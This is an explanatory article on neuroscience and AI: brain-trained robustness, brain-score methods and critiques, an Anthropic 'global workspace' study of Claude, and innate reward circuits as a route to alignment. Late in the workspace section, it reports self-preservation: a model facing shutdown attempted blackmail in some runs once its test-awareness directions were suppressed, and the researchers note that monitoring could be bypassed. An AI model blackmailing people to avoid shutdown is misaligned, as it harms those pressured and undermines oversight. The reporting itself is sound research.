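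Later groups turned to macaques. In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues built a fixed front end that imitates V1 and attached it to standard networks. They used recordings to set its properties but did not train on them directly. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) describes a network that learned to classify images and predict V1 responses at the same time. In 2022 Dapello's group matched a network's similarities to those of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects. The table gives the results as Mineault and colleagues report them.

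| Study | Recordings | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | About 8,000 mouse V1 neurons | Random noise (σ = 0.08) | 22.5% with ten categories, 12.9% with a hundred |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2020 | 102 macaque V1 neurons | Strong adversarial attack | 18.1% to 37.1%, depending on the network |
| *Towards robust vision*, 2021 | 458 macaque V1 neurons | Distorted images | 9.0% |
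| Dapello and colleagues, 2022 | 188 macaque IT neurons | Attack of up to 0.001 per pixel | 20.9% |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2022 | The same | Attack of up to 0.002 per pixel, on a different set of images | 11.1% |

The attacks in the 2022 study were very weak. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step on the usual 256-step scale, whereas standard tests commonly allow four or eight steps.

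Noise may explain some of the large gains from 2020. Dapello's front end responds with some random variation, as real neurons do. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that such variation is surprisingly effective against attacks, in networks for hearing as well as for vision. Developers can add this noise without recording from monkeys.

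### Monkey neurons are vulnerable too

These projects assumed that the brain's own representations resist attack. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* by designing small image changes to disrupt the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system. The neurons were about as susceptible as the units of artificial networks trained to resist attacks.

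Monkeys may still be harder to fool than those networks, because an animal's decision draws on many neurons and later stages of processing may correct errors in individual cells. But the combined loss trains a network to match the activity of recorded neurons, not the animal's final judgement. If those neurons are no more robust than the best artificial units, matching them more closely is unlikely to produce a network much more robust than existing ones.

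Engineers make networks robust mainly through adversarial training, which means training them on altered images. This takes a lot of computing power and only partly works. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks for small-image benchmarks took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and they still do worse than people. Even so, brain data has to outperform adversarial training, and most of the studies compared their networks only with ones that had no defence against altered images.

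Mineault and colleagues simulated the missing comparison. They made one artificial network robust through adversarial training and used it as a stand-in for the brain, so they could generate as much "neural" data as they liked. They trained student networks on a simple digit-recognition task, with or without also training them to match the stand-in's internal activity. The table shows accuracy under attack with the smallest training set.

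| How the student was trained | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the stand-in's internal activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point. In a second simulation, which used small photographs, the benefit of matching internal activity shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise to that activity. Real recordings are noisy, and a real brain may be a less robust teacher than the stand-in. Mineault and colleagues concluded that neural data offers a rather narrow direct path to robust networks, though they still hope that understanding the brain will inspire better algorithms.

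### Replacing the mouse with pixels

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) asked whether Li's method needs neural data from mice. They compared the image similarities from Li's model of mouse V1 with similarities calculated directly from the images' pixels, and found a correlation of 0.83.

Using the raw pixel similarities in Li's loss helped against random noise and one kind of attack but not against another. The researchers then simplified the target for each pair of images, setting it to almost 1 if their pixel similarity was above a threshold (typically 0.8), almost −1 if it was below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. The network learned to treat nearly identical images as the same and most other pairs as unrelated.

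With this rule, the network was as robust as the one trained on mouse data against both random noise and the two attacks. Neither network resisted a third attack, called SimBA. The pixel rule mainly protected against fine-grained changes to an image. The network also did worse on distorted images than several publicly available networks built for robustness.

This is the clearest test so far of whether the recordings themselves matter, and for mouse V1 they don't seem to. They were still useful as a source of ideas, because Attias and colleagues found their rule by asking what the mouse data contained. The result may not extend to areas such as IT, where neurons respond to more complex features that pixel similarity wouldn't capture. Attias and colleagues also tested only attacks that don't require access to the network's internal workings.

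The case for neural recordings as a defence against adversarial images was therefore weaker at the start of 2025 than it had seemed in 2020. The 2025 twin of mouse visual cortex doesn't change this, because its tests on new kinds of image did not include adversarial ones. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording how neurons respond to adversarial images and comparing brain-trained networks with the best existing defences.

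### Tuning speech models on human brain scans

Work with human recordings has concentrated on language. In brain-tuning, researchers take a model already trained on ordinary data and train it further to predict brain activity. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) applied this to three small speech models: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound. It used fMRI scans of eight people who each listened to 27 podcast stories totaling 6.4 hours.

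The scanner took an image about every two seconds. For each participant, the team kept the 30,000 to 50,000 voxels with the most reliable signal, from areas involved in hearing and language. A readout layer averaged the model's activity over a stretch of audio and used the average to predict each voxel's signal. The training objective had no task term, so the model's existing abilities depended on what it had learned earlier. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each participant.

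After brain-tuning, Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT predicted new scans of language areas about 30% better, while Whisper showed no significant gain. This measure, a brain score, can rise for reasons unrelated to how a model works, so performance on other tasks is more relevant to developers. The team tested speech recognition, identifying words and speech sounds, classifying types of sentence, understanding spoken commands and recognising emotion. Brain-tuning improved all three models on every task except emotion.

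The researchers also trained copies of the models on other targets, using the same stories:

| Training target | Result |
|---|---|
| fMRI scans in the wrong order | Generally worse than before tuning |
| The audio alone, with the model's original training method | About the same as before tuning |
| Internal activity of a larger speech model | Same or better than before tuning, but generally below brain-tuning |
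| Internal activity of a text model (GPT-2 or Llama 2) | Better on two tasks, the same two on which brain-tuning helped most |

The first two controls show that the gains don't come from extra training or repeated exposure to the stories. The scans contained useful information about the audio, and the models learned from it. For Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, the gains came from a small amount of data, since 6.4 hours is less than 0.7% of the roughly 960 hours they originally trained on.

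The results for Whisper call for some caution. Before tuning, Whisper's sound-processing part scored close to chance on many of the tasks, even though Whisper is good at transcribing speech. For every task except speech recognition, the researchers tested what a simple weighted sum could extract from the model's activity. Brain-tuning may have worked partly by making information the model already had easier to extract with a weighted sum.

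### Sharing one model across people

Because fMRI is expensive, training a separate model for every person is impractical. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained a single model on fMRI recordings from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. They mapped the three brains onto a common template so that one readout could work for all three. For each stretch of audio, they trained the model on each person's response in turn, which worked better than training on the average response. They trained only a set of added parameters equal to 0.6% of the model's size.

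To match the original model's best predictions for people whose scans the researchers had not used in tuning, the new model needed only about a fifth as much fMRI data, while a model tuned on one person needed about twice that amount. With all the data, predictions improved by up to 50%. The new model also predicted the scans of 16 people from a different study, who had listened to a different story, nearly as well as a model tuned on those people.

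These advances help neuroscientists who want to predict brain activity, but the benefit for AI is less clear. In Moussa and Toneva's tests, the brain-tuned model got better at identifying speech sounds and classifying sentences as the amount of brain data grew. But with all the data, nearly 50 hours of brain scans, it only matched a copy tuned on the internal activity of a text model that processed the same stories. The text model was Llama 2, which anyone can download.

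These are the two tasks on which text models had helped in the earlier study, so they are a hard test for brain data. In that study, brain-tuning also improved three tasks on which text models did not help, which suggests that the scans may contain information that text models lack. Moussa and Toneva did not repeat those three tasks with the larger dataset. Neither study had people label the stories as a control, for example by rating what each passage was about, so neither compares brain data with behavioural data.

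Neither study tests safety properties such as honesty, resistance to manipulation or willingness to refuse a harmful request. As of late 2024, Mineault and colleagues had found no clear demonstration that brain-tuning improves safety. They cite one attempt to fine-tune large language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions. It found no benefit, and they suggest it may have used too little data.

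### Whether behaviour would do as well

Behavioural data is the strongest alternative to brain recordings, because it also comes from people, is much cheaper, and can provide some of the benefits researchers hope to get from recordings. Mineault and colleagues describe a project in which people judged which of several images were most alike. Researchers used the answers to train a model that could produce many more judgements of this kind, then fine-tuned vision models on the model's judgements. The vision models learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar images. In another project, people clicked on the parts of a picture that helped them recognise it, and researchers trained networks to focus on the same parts. The networks became more resistant to some adversarial attacks and more similar to neurons in monkey IT cortex.

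Mineault and colleagues see two situations in which recordings could still be worthwhile. One is that they might provide more information for the money. The paper estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits per second and cites an estimate that many other kinds of behaviour convey at most 10. It then compares these figures with the rates at which researchers have decoded information from human brains:

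| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 39 |
| Many other kinds of behaviour | up to 10 |
| Electrodes in the brain, decoding speech | 8.7 to 13.3 |
| Electrodes in the brain, decoding handwriting | 6.6 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding intended movements | 0.09 |

At these rates, 16 hours of fMRI would provide about as much information as three hours of talking. The comparison is rough, because a better decoder might extract more from the same scans. But it also overstates the recordings' value for training AI, since most of these decoders recover words or letters that a healthy person could have spoken or written. Recordings are valuable for training when they add information that the person's behaviour doesn't already reveal, and these figures don't measure that.

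Neural recordings could also help if some information isn't available from behaviour at all. People often can't explain how they avoided a car accident or sensed that a stranger was untrustworthy, and they may misreport their motives. A recording might show the steps that led to a decision, and a model trained on those steps might generalise better than one trained only on the decision. Mineault and colleagues compare this with training language models on each step of a solution as well as on the final answer.

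This is the best argument for using brain data in AI safety, but also the hardest to test. To train a model on someone's hidden intentions, researchers first have to know which patterns of brain activity correspond to them, and they usually learn this from what people say or do. To check whether the recordings add anything, researchers could test whether they predict a person's later choices in new situations better than the person's answers and reaction times do.

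Such an experiment would need far more data per person than most scanning studies collect. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording each participant for at least tens of hours, and ideally hundreds, while they play games that involve cooperation, deception or moral choices. The Courtois NeuroMod project has already scanned people while they watched about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*, and preliminary results suggest that tuning on these scans improves audio models. But watching a sitcom doesn't require the kinds of decisions that matter most for safety.

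## Whether AI models and brains represent things alike

Brain-tuning makes a model's internal activity more like a brain's, but ordinary AI models may already resemble brains to some extent. If they do, people could predict an AI system's behaviour partly from their experience of dealing with other people, which Mineault and colleagues count among the attractions of human-like AI. Most of the evidence on this resemblance comes from brain scores, and researchers disagree about what a high score means.

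### How researchers compute a brain score

Researchers present the same sentences or images to a person and to a model. For each one, they record the brain's response, r, and the activity of one of the model's layers, h. They then fit a readout layer like the one used in brain-tuning, with its own weights w for each neuron or fMRI voxel, but leave the model itself unchanged. The best weights make this total as small as possible:

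Σ(r − w · h)² + λ|w|²

The first part is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this method ridge regression.

The researchers next predict the responses to sentences or images that they left out of the fitting. They compare the errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the average response:

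R² = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ baseline's squared error)

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach an R² of 1. Researchers estimate the highest possible score, the noise ceiling, from how closely repeated recordings or different people's recordings match. They then divide the model's R² by this ceiling.

Suppose a model has a single unit, whose activity for three training sentences is −1, 0 and 1. A voxel's responses, measured from their average, are −2, 0 and 2. The best weight is Σhr / (Σh² + λ), so if λ is 2, the weight is 4 / (2 + 2) = 1. For two new sentences, the unit's activity is −1 and 2. Since the weight is 1, the predicted responses are also −1 and 2. If the recorded responses are −2 and 1, the squared errors total 1 + 1 = 2. The baseline predicts 0 both times, so its squared errors total 4 + 1 = 5. R² is then 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. With a noise ceiling of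 0.8, the brain score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Representational similarity analysis compares the similarities between pairs of stimuli in the model with those in the brain, without fitting any weights. The similarity loss that Li and colleagues used for training makes the same comparison. For example, a network's similarities might be 0.9 for dog and wolf, 0.3 for wolf and car, and 0.2 for dog and car, while a brain's are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the pairs in the same order, so they match perfectly on a rank-based measure.

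The two methods can give different results. A layer may have more than a thousand units, and ridge regression can give most of the weight to the few that help predict brain activity, so a model can get a high brain score even if most of its activity is unlike the brain's. Similarity analysis usually weights all units equally, so a large irrelevant signal can hide a real match. Neither method shows why the model and the brain vary together.

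### The evidence for a resemblance

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it tended to predict the responses of neurons in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, even though it had not been trained on neural data.

The most influential study for language is a 2021 paper by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, who compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest. On one dataset it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word, so the researchers took this as evidence that the brain may do the same. Even untrained networks scored well, which led to speculation that the transformer design itself is brain-like.

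Larger models also seemed to do better. In 2023 Richard Antonello and colleagues found that scores for predicting fMRI recordings rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size, up to 30 billion parameters.

More recent work suggests that the match is widespread but not very specific. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used brain recordings of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages, and the match held across layers and architectures more consistently than earlier work had implied. But if many different designs match the brain, a high score gives little information about which design works as the brain does. The researchers also tested whether next-word prediction could explain the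 results, but their measure, how surprising each word was, did not reproduce the pattern of scores across layers.

### How sentence length and position inflate the score

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets from the 2021 study, focusing on two fMRI experiments. In these experiments, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence.

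The original study had divided individual sentences at random between the training and test sets. fMRI signals change slowly, so scans taken during neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. If the first and third sentences of a passage are in the training set and the second is in the test set, a model can predict the second scan fairly well just by representing the three sentences as neighbours.

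To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features with no information about language. The features were numbers that were similar for nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated across passages. With random splits, they predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did, and they accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When the researchers kept each passage entirely in either the training set or the test set, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers largely reversed, and the middle layers went from worst to best.

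This also casts doubt on some claims about training. Feghhi and colleagues list several other studies that used random splits on this dataset. One found that models predict brain responses well even when trained on only as much text as a child might realistically encounter. Another found that models match the brain better after developers tune them to follow instructions.

When whole passages were held out, GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variance in the brain's language areas, before any correction for noise. Feghhi and colleagues added simpler features one at a time, and the table shows how much of that explained variance the features could account for at each step.

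| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also word meanings, ignoring context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also the sense each word has in its sentence | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Most of the score therefore reflects a sentence's position, length and words. Only a small part depends on combining words in context, which is what distinguishes a large language model from a dictionary. The researchers derived some of these features from language models, so those features are not independent of what they were testing. But the second row hardly changed when they used GloVe, an older and much simpler set of word descriptions.

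Sentence length and position in the text explain the scores of untrained networks even more simply. The researchers added up the network's activity over all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences produced larger totals. The network also labels each word with its position. Length and position accounted for 98.4% of the untrained network's explained variance in one experiment and 100% in the other, which removes this evidence that the transformer design is inherently brain-like.

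The other two datasets gave similar results. In one, recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6% of what the trained GPT2-XL explained. In the other, recorded while people listened to stories in a scanner, GPT2-XL did no better than chance when the researchers held out whole stories.

### A stricter test, and the replies

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied tougher controls to three other datasets. The controls included random features with similar statistical properties, and the model's own activity shifted in time so that it no longer lined up with the words. To pass, a model had to predict the recordings better than the best control and reproduce the pattern of matches between one brain recording and another. Removing a particular kind of information from the model also had to worsen the predictions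 expected to depend on it, and the model had to match the recordings nearly as well as brains match each other.

None of the 146 combined assessments passed. If Jia had required only an improvement over a simple baseline, 196 of 414 comparisons would have counted as positive. Time-shifted activity was among the controls that most often did best, so some of the apparent match did not depend on which word the person was hearing.

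Human brain recordings did not always pass the test either, which weakens the negative result. Jia, the preprint's only author, tested part of the method by putting one brain recording in the model's place. Repeated recordings passed on one dataset, but recordings from different people failed on another. A model that fails on that second dataset may be no less brain-like than another person's brain. Also, 378 of the 414 comparisons came from a single dataset. Jia says the result is not a general verdict on language models.

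Defenders of brain scores have other replies. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where complex features might have a much larger advantage over simple ones. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) argues that the match between models and brains is specific to human language, which would be hard to explain if any large set of numbers could predict the recordings. Also, if a model and a brain both represent word meaning, that is a real similarity, even if a simple word list captures much of it.

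*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) offers a more direct reply by changing the match with the brain. The researchers trained models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These models became worse at language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. The researchers conclude that a match with the brain is crucial for strong linguistic performance.

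The experiment suggests that the information behind brain scores is useful to a language model. But any system that handles language needs information about meaning and grammar, so removing it would make a model worse at both the tasks and the brain predictions. Models and brains could therefore still use the same information in quite different ways.

### Better image classifiers and worse models of vision

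In vision, brain scores seem to have stopped rising as AI improves. They should have kept rising if good performance required brain-like processing. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), by Linsley and colleagues, reports that networks built for high performance are becoming worse models of IT cortex, where Yamins had found the opposite trend. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the same general argument.

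One plausible explanation is that a task such as naming photographs can be solved in many ways. Early networks may have improved by finding features that monkeys also use, and later ones by finding cues that monkeys don't use. The decline is not inevitable, though, because networks became more similar to IT neurons when they were trained on where people clicked in pictures.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argue that researchers should rely less on how well models predict brain recordings and more on difficult psychological experiments. In a well-known 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People usually classified a cat with elephant skin as a cat, but standard networks tended to classify it as an elephant. This difference doesn't show up in natural photographs, because real cats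 have both the shape and the texture of cats. Larger networks built since then rely more on shape.

A brain score from tests on ordinary images or stories measures how well a model matches people on similar material. It may not predict the model's behaviour on unusual inputs, where safety problems often arise, because two systems that agree on all ordinary inputs may still diverge there.

### A "global workspace" in language models

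A model might also resemble a brain in how it organises information, even if its individual patterns of activity don't match. According to global workspace theory, an influential but contested account of human consciousness, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all the processors, so the person can talk about it or reason with it. The workspace can hold only a little at a time.

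Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in models made by their company, Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the idea that people can report what is in their workspace, and searched for internal activity that the model could put into words.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would change the activity at the final layer, at the same point in the text or later:

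J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

The researchers averaged over 1,000 texts so that J captures the activity's usual effect rather than its effect in one text. A language model's last step converts final-layer activity into a score for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Applying J and then this last step to a middle layer's activity gives a ranked list of the tokens that the activity tends to make more likely, immediately or later. Each token thus has its own direction in the layer's activity. The researchers call combinations of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, the J-space. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activity.

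The researchers changed this activity to test whether the model uses it. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model completes it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readout of the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed to "6". Similar swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

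In a larger version, the researchers represented each hidden concept without using the J-lens, then split that representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although it carried only about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they held the relevant J-space activity fixed.

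According to Anthropic, the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage. Suppressing the most active J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero in the strongest version of the test, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

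The capacity also seems limited. About 25 token directions are typically active at once, but many of them correspond to related words. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the relevant layers, and only one or two in a single layer.

### What the workspace finding does not show about brains

Gurnee and colleagues compared a model's behaviour and internal organisation with a theory's description of human cognition. They did not record brains or compute brain scores, so their result can't confirm that the theory describes the brain correctly. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

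Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, were more enthusiastic. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research but also list important differences from the brain. In the brain, loops between regions keep a thought active, whereas activity in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. The model can continue a line of thought beyond a single pass mainly by writing tokens and processing them again. The theory also predicts brain cells with long connections that are specialised for the workspace, while the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's activity.

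Dehaene and Naccache were especially interested in ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing change in brain activity when a person becomes aware of something. After they raised it, the Anthropic team gave the model an artificial blend of two country names. In the early layers, the activity varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, it settled near one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this suggestive but say that ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated.

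In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a single connected system. The J-lens selects directions by how much they influence the model's output, so it would find influential ones even if each worked through a separate mechanism. The study also doesn't show that the model has specialised modules that exchange information through the workspace, as the theory requires. The J-lens can directly identify only concepts whose names are a single token.

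Gurnee and colleagues suggest that brains and models may have arrived at similar solutions because both need to reason flexibly. However, the two cases are not fully independent, because language models learn from human-written text, including much explicit human reasoning. Finding the same organisation in a network trained without human language would be stronger evidence for their suggestion.

The finding is useful for AI safety whether or not the analogy with brains holds. In one test, the model worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The J-lens readout included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the directions for these and related words. Neuroscience supplied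 the idea behind this work, but the evidence about the model's behaviour came from measuring and changing the model itself. The researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, so monitoring the J-space alone would not be enough.

### Which differences matter for predicting behaviour

The gap in energy use between brains and AI affects what AI costs and how many copies people can run, but it barely helps predict how a model will respond to a given input.

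The learning rule has a more indirect effect. Neuroscientists have not found a brain mechanism that, like gradient descent, uses an error at the output to adjust connections many layers away. Changes in synapses seem to depend more on local activity and neuromodulators. Different learning rules may lead to different solutions to the same task, which is one reason not to assume that a model solves a problem as a person would. After training, though, developers can study the model's solution directly without knowing how a brain would have learned the task.

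Differences in memory affect behaviour more directly. A conversation leaves a language model's weights unchanged, so developers can test the same model repeatedly from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. Within a conversation, a transformer can retrieve its internal activity from any earlier point in the text, while human working memory fades within seconds, so people's sense of what someone would forget or lose track of is a poor guide to what a transformer would.

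Training data and objectives probably matter most. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times as many as a child hears in its first ten years. A model can therefore perform well by using patterns that no person could have learned, and it may fail where those patterns don't hold. Similarly, the vision networks that classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant were rewarded in training for correct labels, and texture was often enough to get them.

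A language model also has no body, so it has never learned from hunger, pain or physical danger. It can still act as if it wanted to survive. When the email assistant's input included the announcement of its shutdown, the J-lens readout contained "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Text written by people contains many examples of self-preservation, and a model can learn the behaviour from them without the bodily needs that produced it in animals.

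## Learning human motives from brain circuits

A language model can pick up self-preservation from human writing, but people had motives long before they could write. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that human motives originate in small innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, these circuits supply the rewards from which the much larger cortex learns. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, has developed the idea in essays and interviews. Both hope that developers could give an AI system some of the same drives, which would mean copying part of the brain's objectives without copying all of its wiring.

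### The steering hypothesis

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The argument for borrowing from the steering subsystem has four premises:

1. The learning subsystem starts life with very little specific knowledge and acquires the rest from experience.
2. The steering subsystem is largely innate, and its signals shape what the learning subsystem comes to want.
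3. These signals can become attached to ideas that evolution never encountered, such as a bank balance or a podcast.
4. An AI system that learns in a similar way would acquire similar motives if developers gave it similar signals.

If all four premises are true, developers could find the innate circuits behind human kindness, edit them and build the edited versions into an AI system. Neuroscience can test the first three premises, but the fourth is a prediction about machines that nobody has built.

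### How much the cortex learns

Mineault and colleagues report Byrnes's rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch. The main evidence is that the cortex has a similar layered structure throughout, although its areas do very different jobs. In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group rerouted visual nerve fibres in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to visual edges, and the grown ferrets reacted to lights processed there as if they saw them.

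Zador's examples of innate ability, such as newborn animals that walk and edge detectors in the visual cortex, are evidence against Byrnes's view. Byrnes can accept much of this evidence: the brainstem can run some newborn behaviour by itself, and spontaneous activity in the retina could train the visual cortex before the eyes open. The safety argument doesn't depend on the 96% figure. It requires only that evolution did not wire social motives directly into the cortex, but nobody has established that claim.

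### Evidence for innate steering circuits

A mouse runs for cover when a dark shape expands overhead, even if it has never met a bird of prey. This reaction relies on the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain that works largely independently of the cortex. In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem needs its own senses because it has to respond before the cortex has learned what anything is.

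*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone explained why this matters in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025). A learning network can repeat the same few kinds of cell, much as a programmer can add layers to an artificial network with hardly any extra code. In an innate circuit, particular neurons have to connect to each other without learning, probably by carrying distinctive proteins that make them different cell types.

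The cell counts suggest that these regions contain a lot of innate wiring, but they don't show what it is for. The same regions control breathing, body temperature and hormones, so they might need many cell types even if few were involved in social motives.

Experiments on parenting in mice are more direct. Virgin male mice often attack pups. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the hypothalamus that make the peptide galanin and are active when mice care for pups. Destroying these neurons impaired parenting, while activating them with light made virgin males groom pups instead of attacking them. In 2018 the group traced where the neurons send their signals. A branch to the midbrain promotes grooming, one to the dopamine system makes mice work harder to reach pups, and one to the amygdala reduces their interest in other adults.

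This is good evidence that a few innate cells can produce caring behaviour and influence the reward system. But stimulating the parenting neurons bypasses the step in which the brain recognises a pup. A developer would need to understand how that step works, because it determines what the drive is directed at. Asterisk describes later work from the same laboratory on a hypothalamic circuit that makes isolated mice seek company.

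### How a learned idea could trigger an innate drive

People also care about things the hypothalamus can't represent. Marblestone's example is the shame he would feel if he described a famous scientist's theory badly on a podcast. His genes can't specify which neurons will represent that scientist, because those neurons acquire their role through learning.

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone explained to Patel how one might produce a fear of spiders:

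- A small dark object runs towards a child, and an innate circuit makes the child flinch.
- A predictor receives signals from many cortical neurons and learns which ones tend to be active just before a flinch.
- Neurons that represent spiders are often active at those moments, so their connections to the predictor strengthen, while irrelevant connections weaken.
- Years later, someone says "there's a spider on your back". The same neurons become active, the predictor signals that a flinch is likely, and the steering subsystem reacts although nothing has moved.

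The steering subsystem needs only the forecast of its own response, not the concept of a spider. Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including ones for laughing, crying and being with a friend. In the same way, a predictor trained on simple signs of friendliness, such as a smiling face, could attach social drives to the learned concept of a colleague.

Some evidence supports this kind of learning. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and colleagues built a computer model with an innate detector for one object making another move. The model used this cue to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn where people were looking. Young songbirds generate rewards from a learned standard. They memorise an adult's song and practise it, and their dopamine neurons fire more when a note is closer to the memory than expected. When a bird sings to a potential mate,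 its brain suppresses these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, so a fly's brain can learn many separate associations at once.

None of these examples involves an abstract social idea such as status. Asterisk acknowledges that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated and his account of how particular social instincts work is incomplete.

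### Why connectomics appeals to safety researchers

Experience shapes much of an adult's cortex, so a map of it resembles a list of a trained network's weights, which gives only indirect evidence about the algorithm that produced them. If the hypothesis is right, connections in the hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly innate, and a map of them would help show how the brain calculates its rewards. Byrnes concludes that researchers could use connectomics to learn about human motives without learning much about how to copy the brain's learning algorithms.

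Byrnes cares about the order because he thinks anyone who understood the cortex's learning algorithm could soon build a very powerful AI, and might have no idea how to make it compassionate. Intelligence probably requires a few drives, such as curiosity, but he doubts it requires social ones. He points to highly capable people who have very little empathy.

Marblestone told Patel that connectomes would also help determine how the cortex learns, for instance whether it uses something like gradient descent. He suspects that evolution's specialised training signals help explain how people learn so much from so little data. If he is right, a map of the steering circuits could make AI systems more capable as well as safer.

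In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that the US Congress spend $150 million over five years to map the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose species with contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. According to the proposal, nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. Payne leads E11 Bio, the Convergent Research project that is developing protein barcodes, so both authors have a stake in the technology.

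They expect the cost of a brain to fall to about $30 million. For a mouse, that would be $600,000 per 10 cubic millimetres, whereas the project list by Zanichelli and colleagues gives at least $10 million for that volume. For a tree shrew, whose brain is about six times as large, the cost per volume would have to be even lower. They expect later brains to be cheaper because the project would reuse its equipment, but the budget still depends on a steep fall in costs.

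Another problem is that prairie voles and mice differ in many ways unrelated to pair bonding, so researchers couldn't tell which differences in wiring mattered. Meadow voles would make a better comparison because they are closely related to prairie voles but don't usually form lasting pairs.

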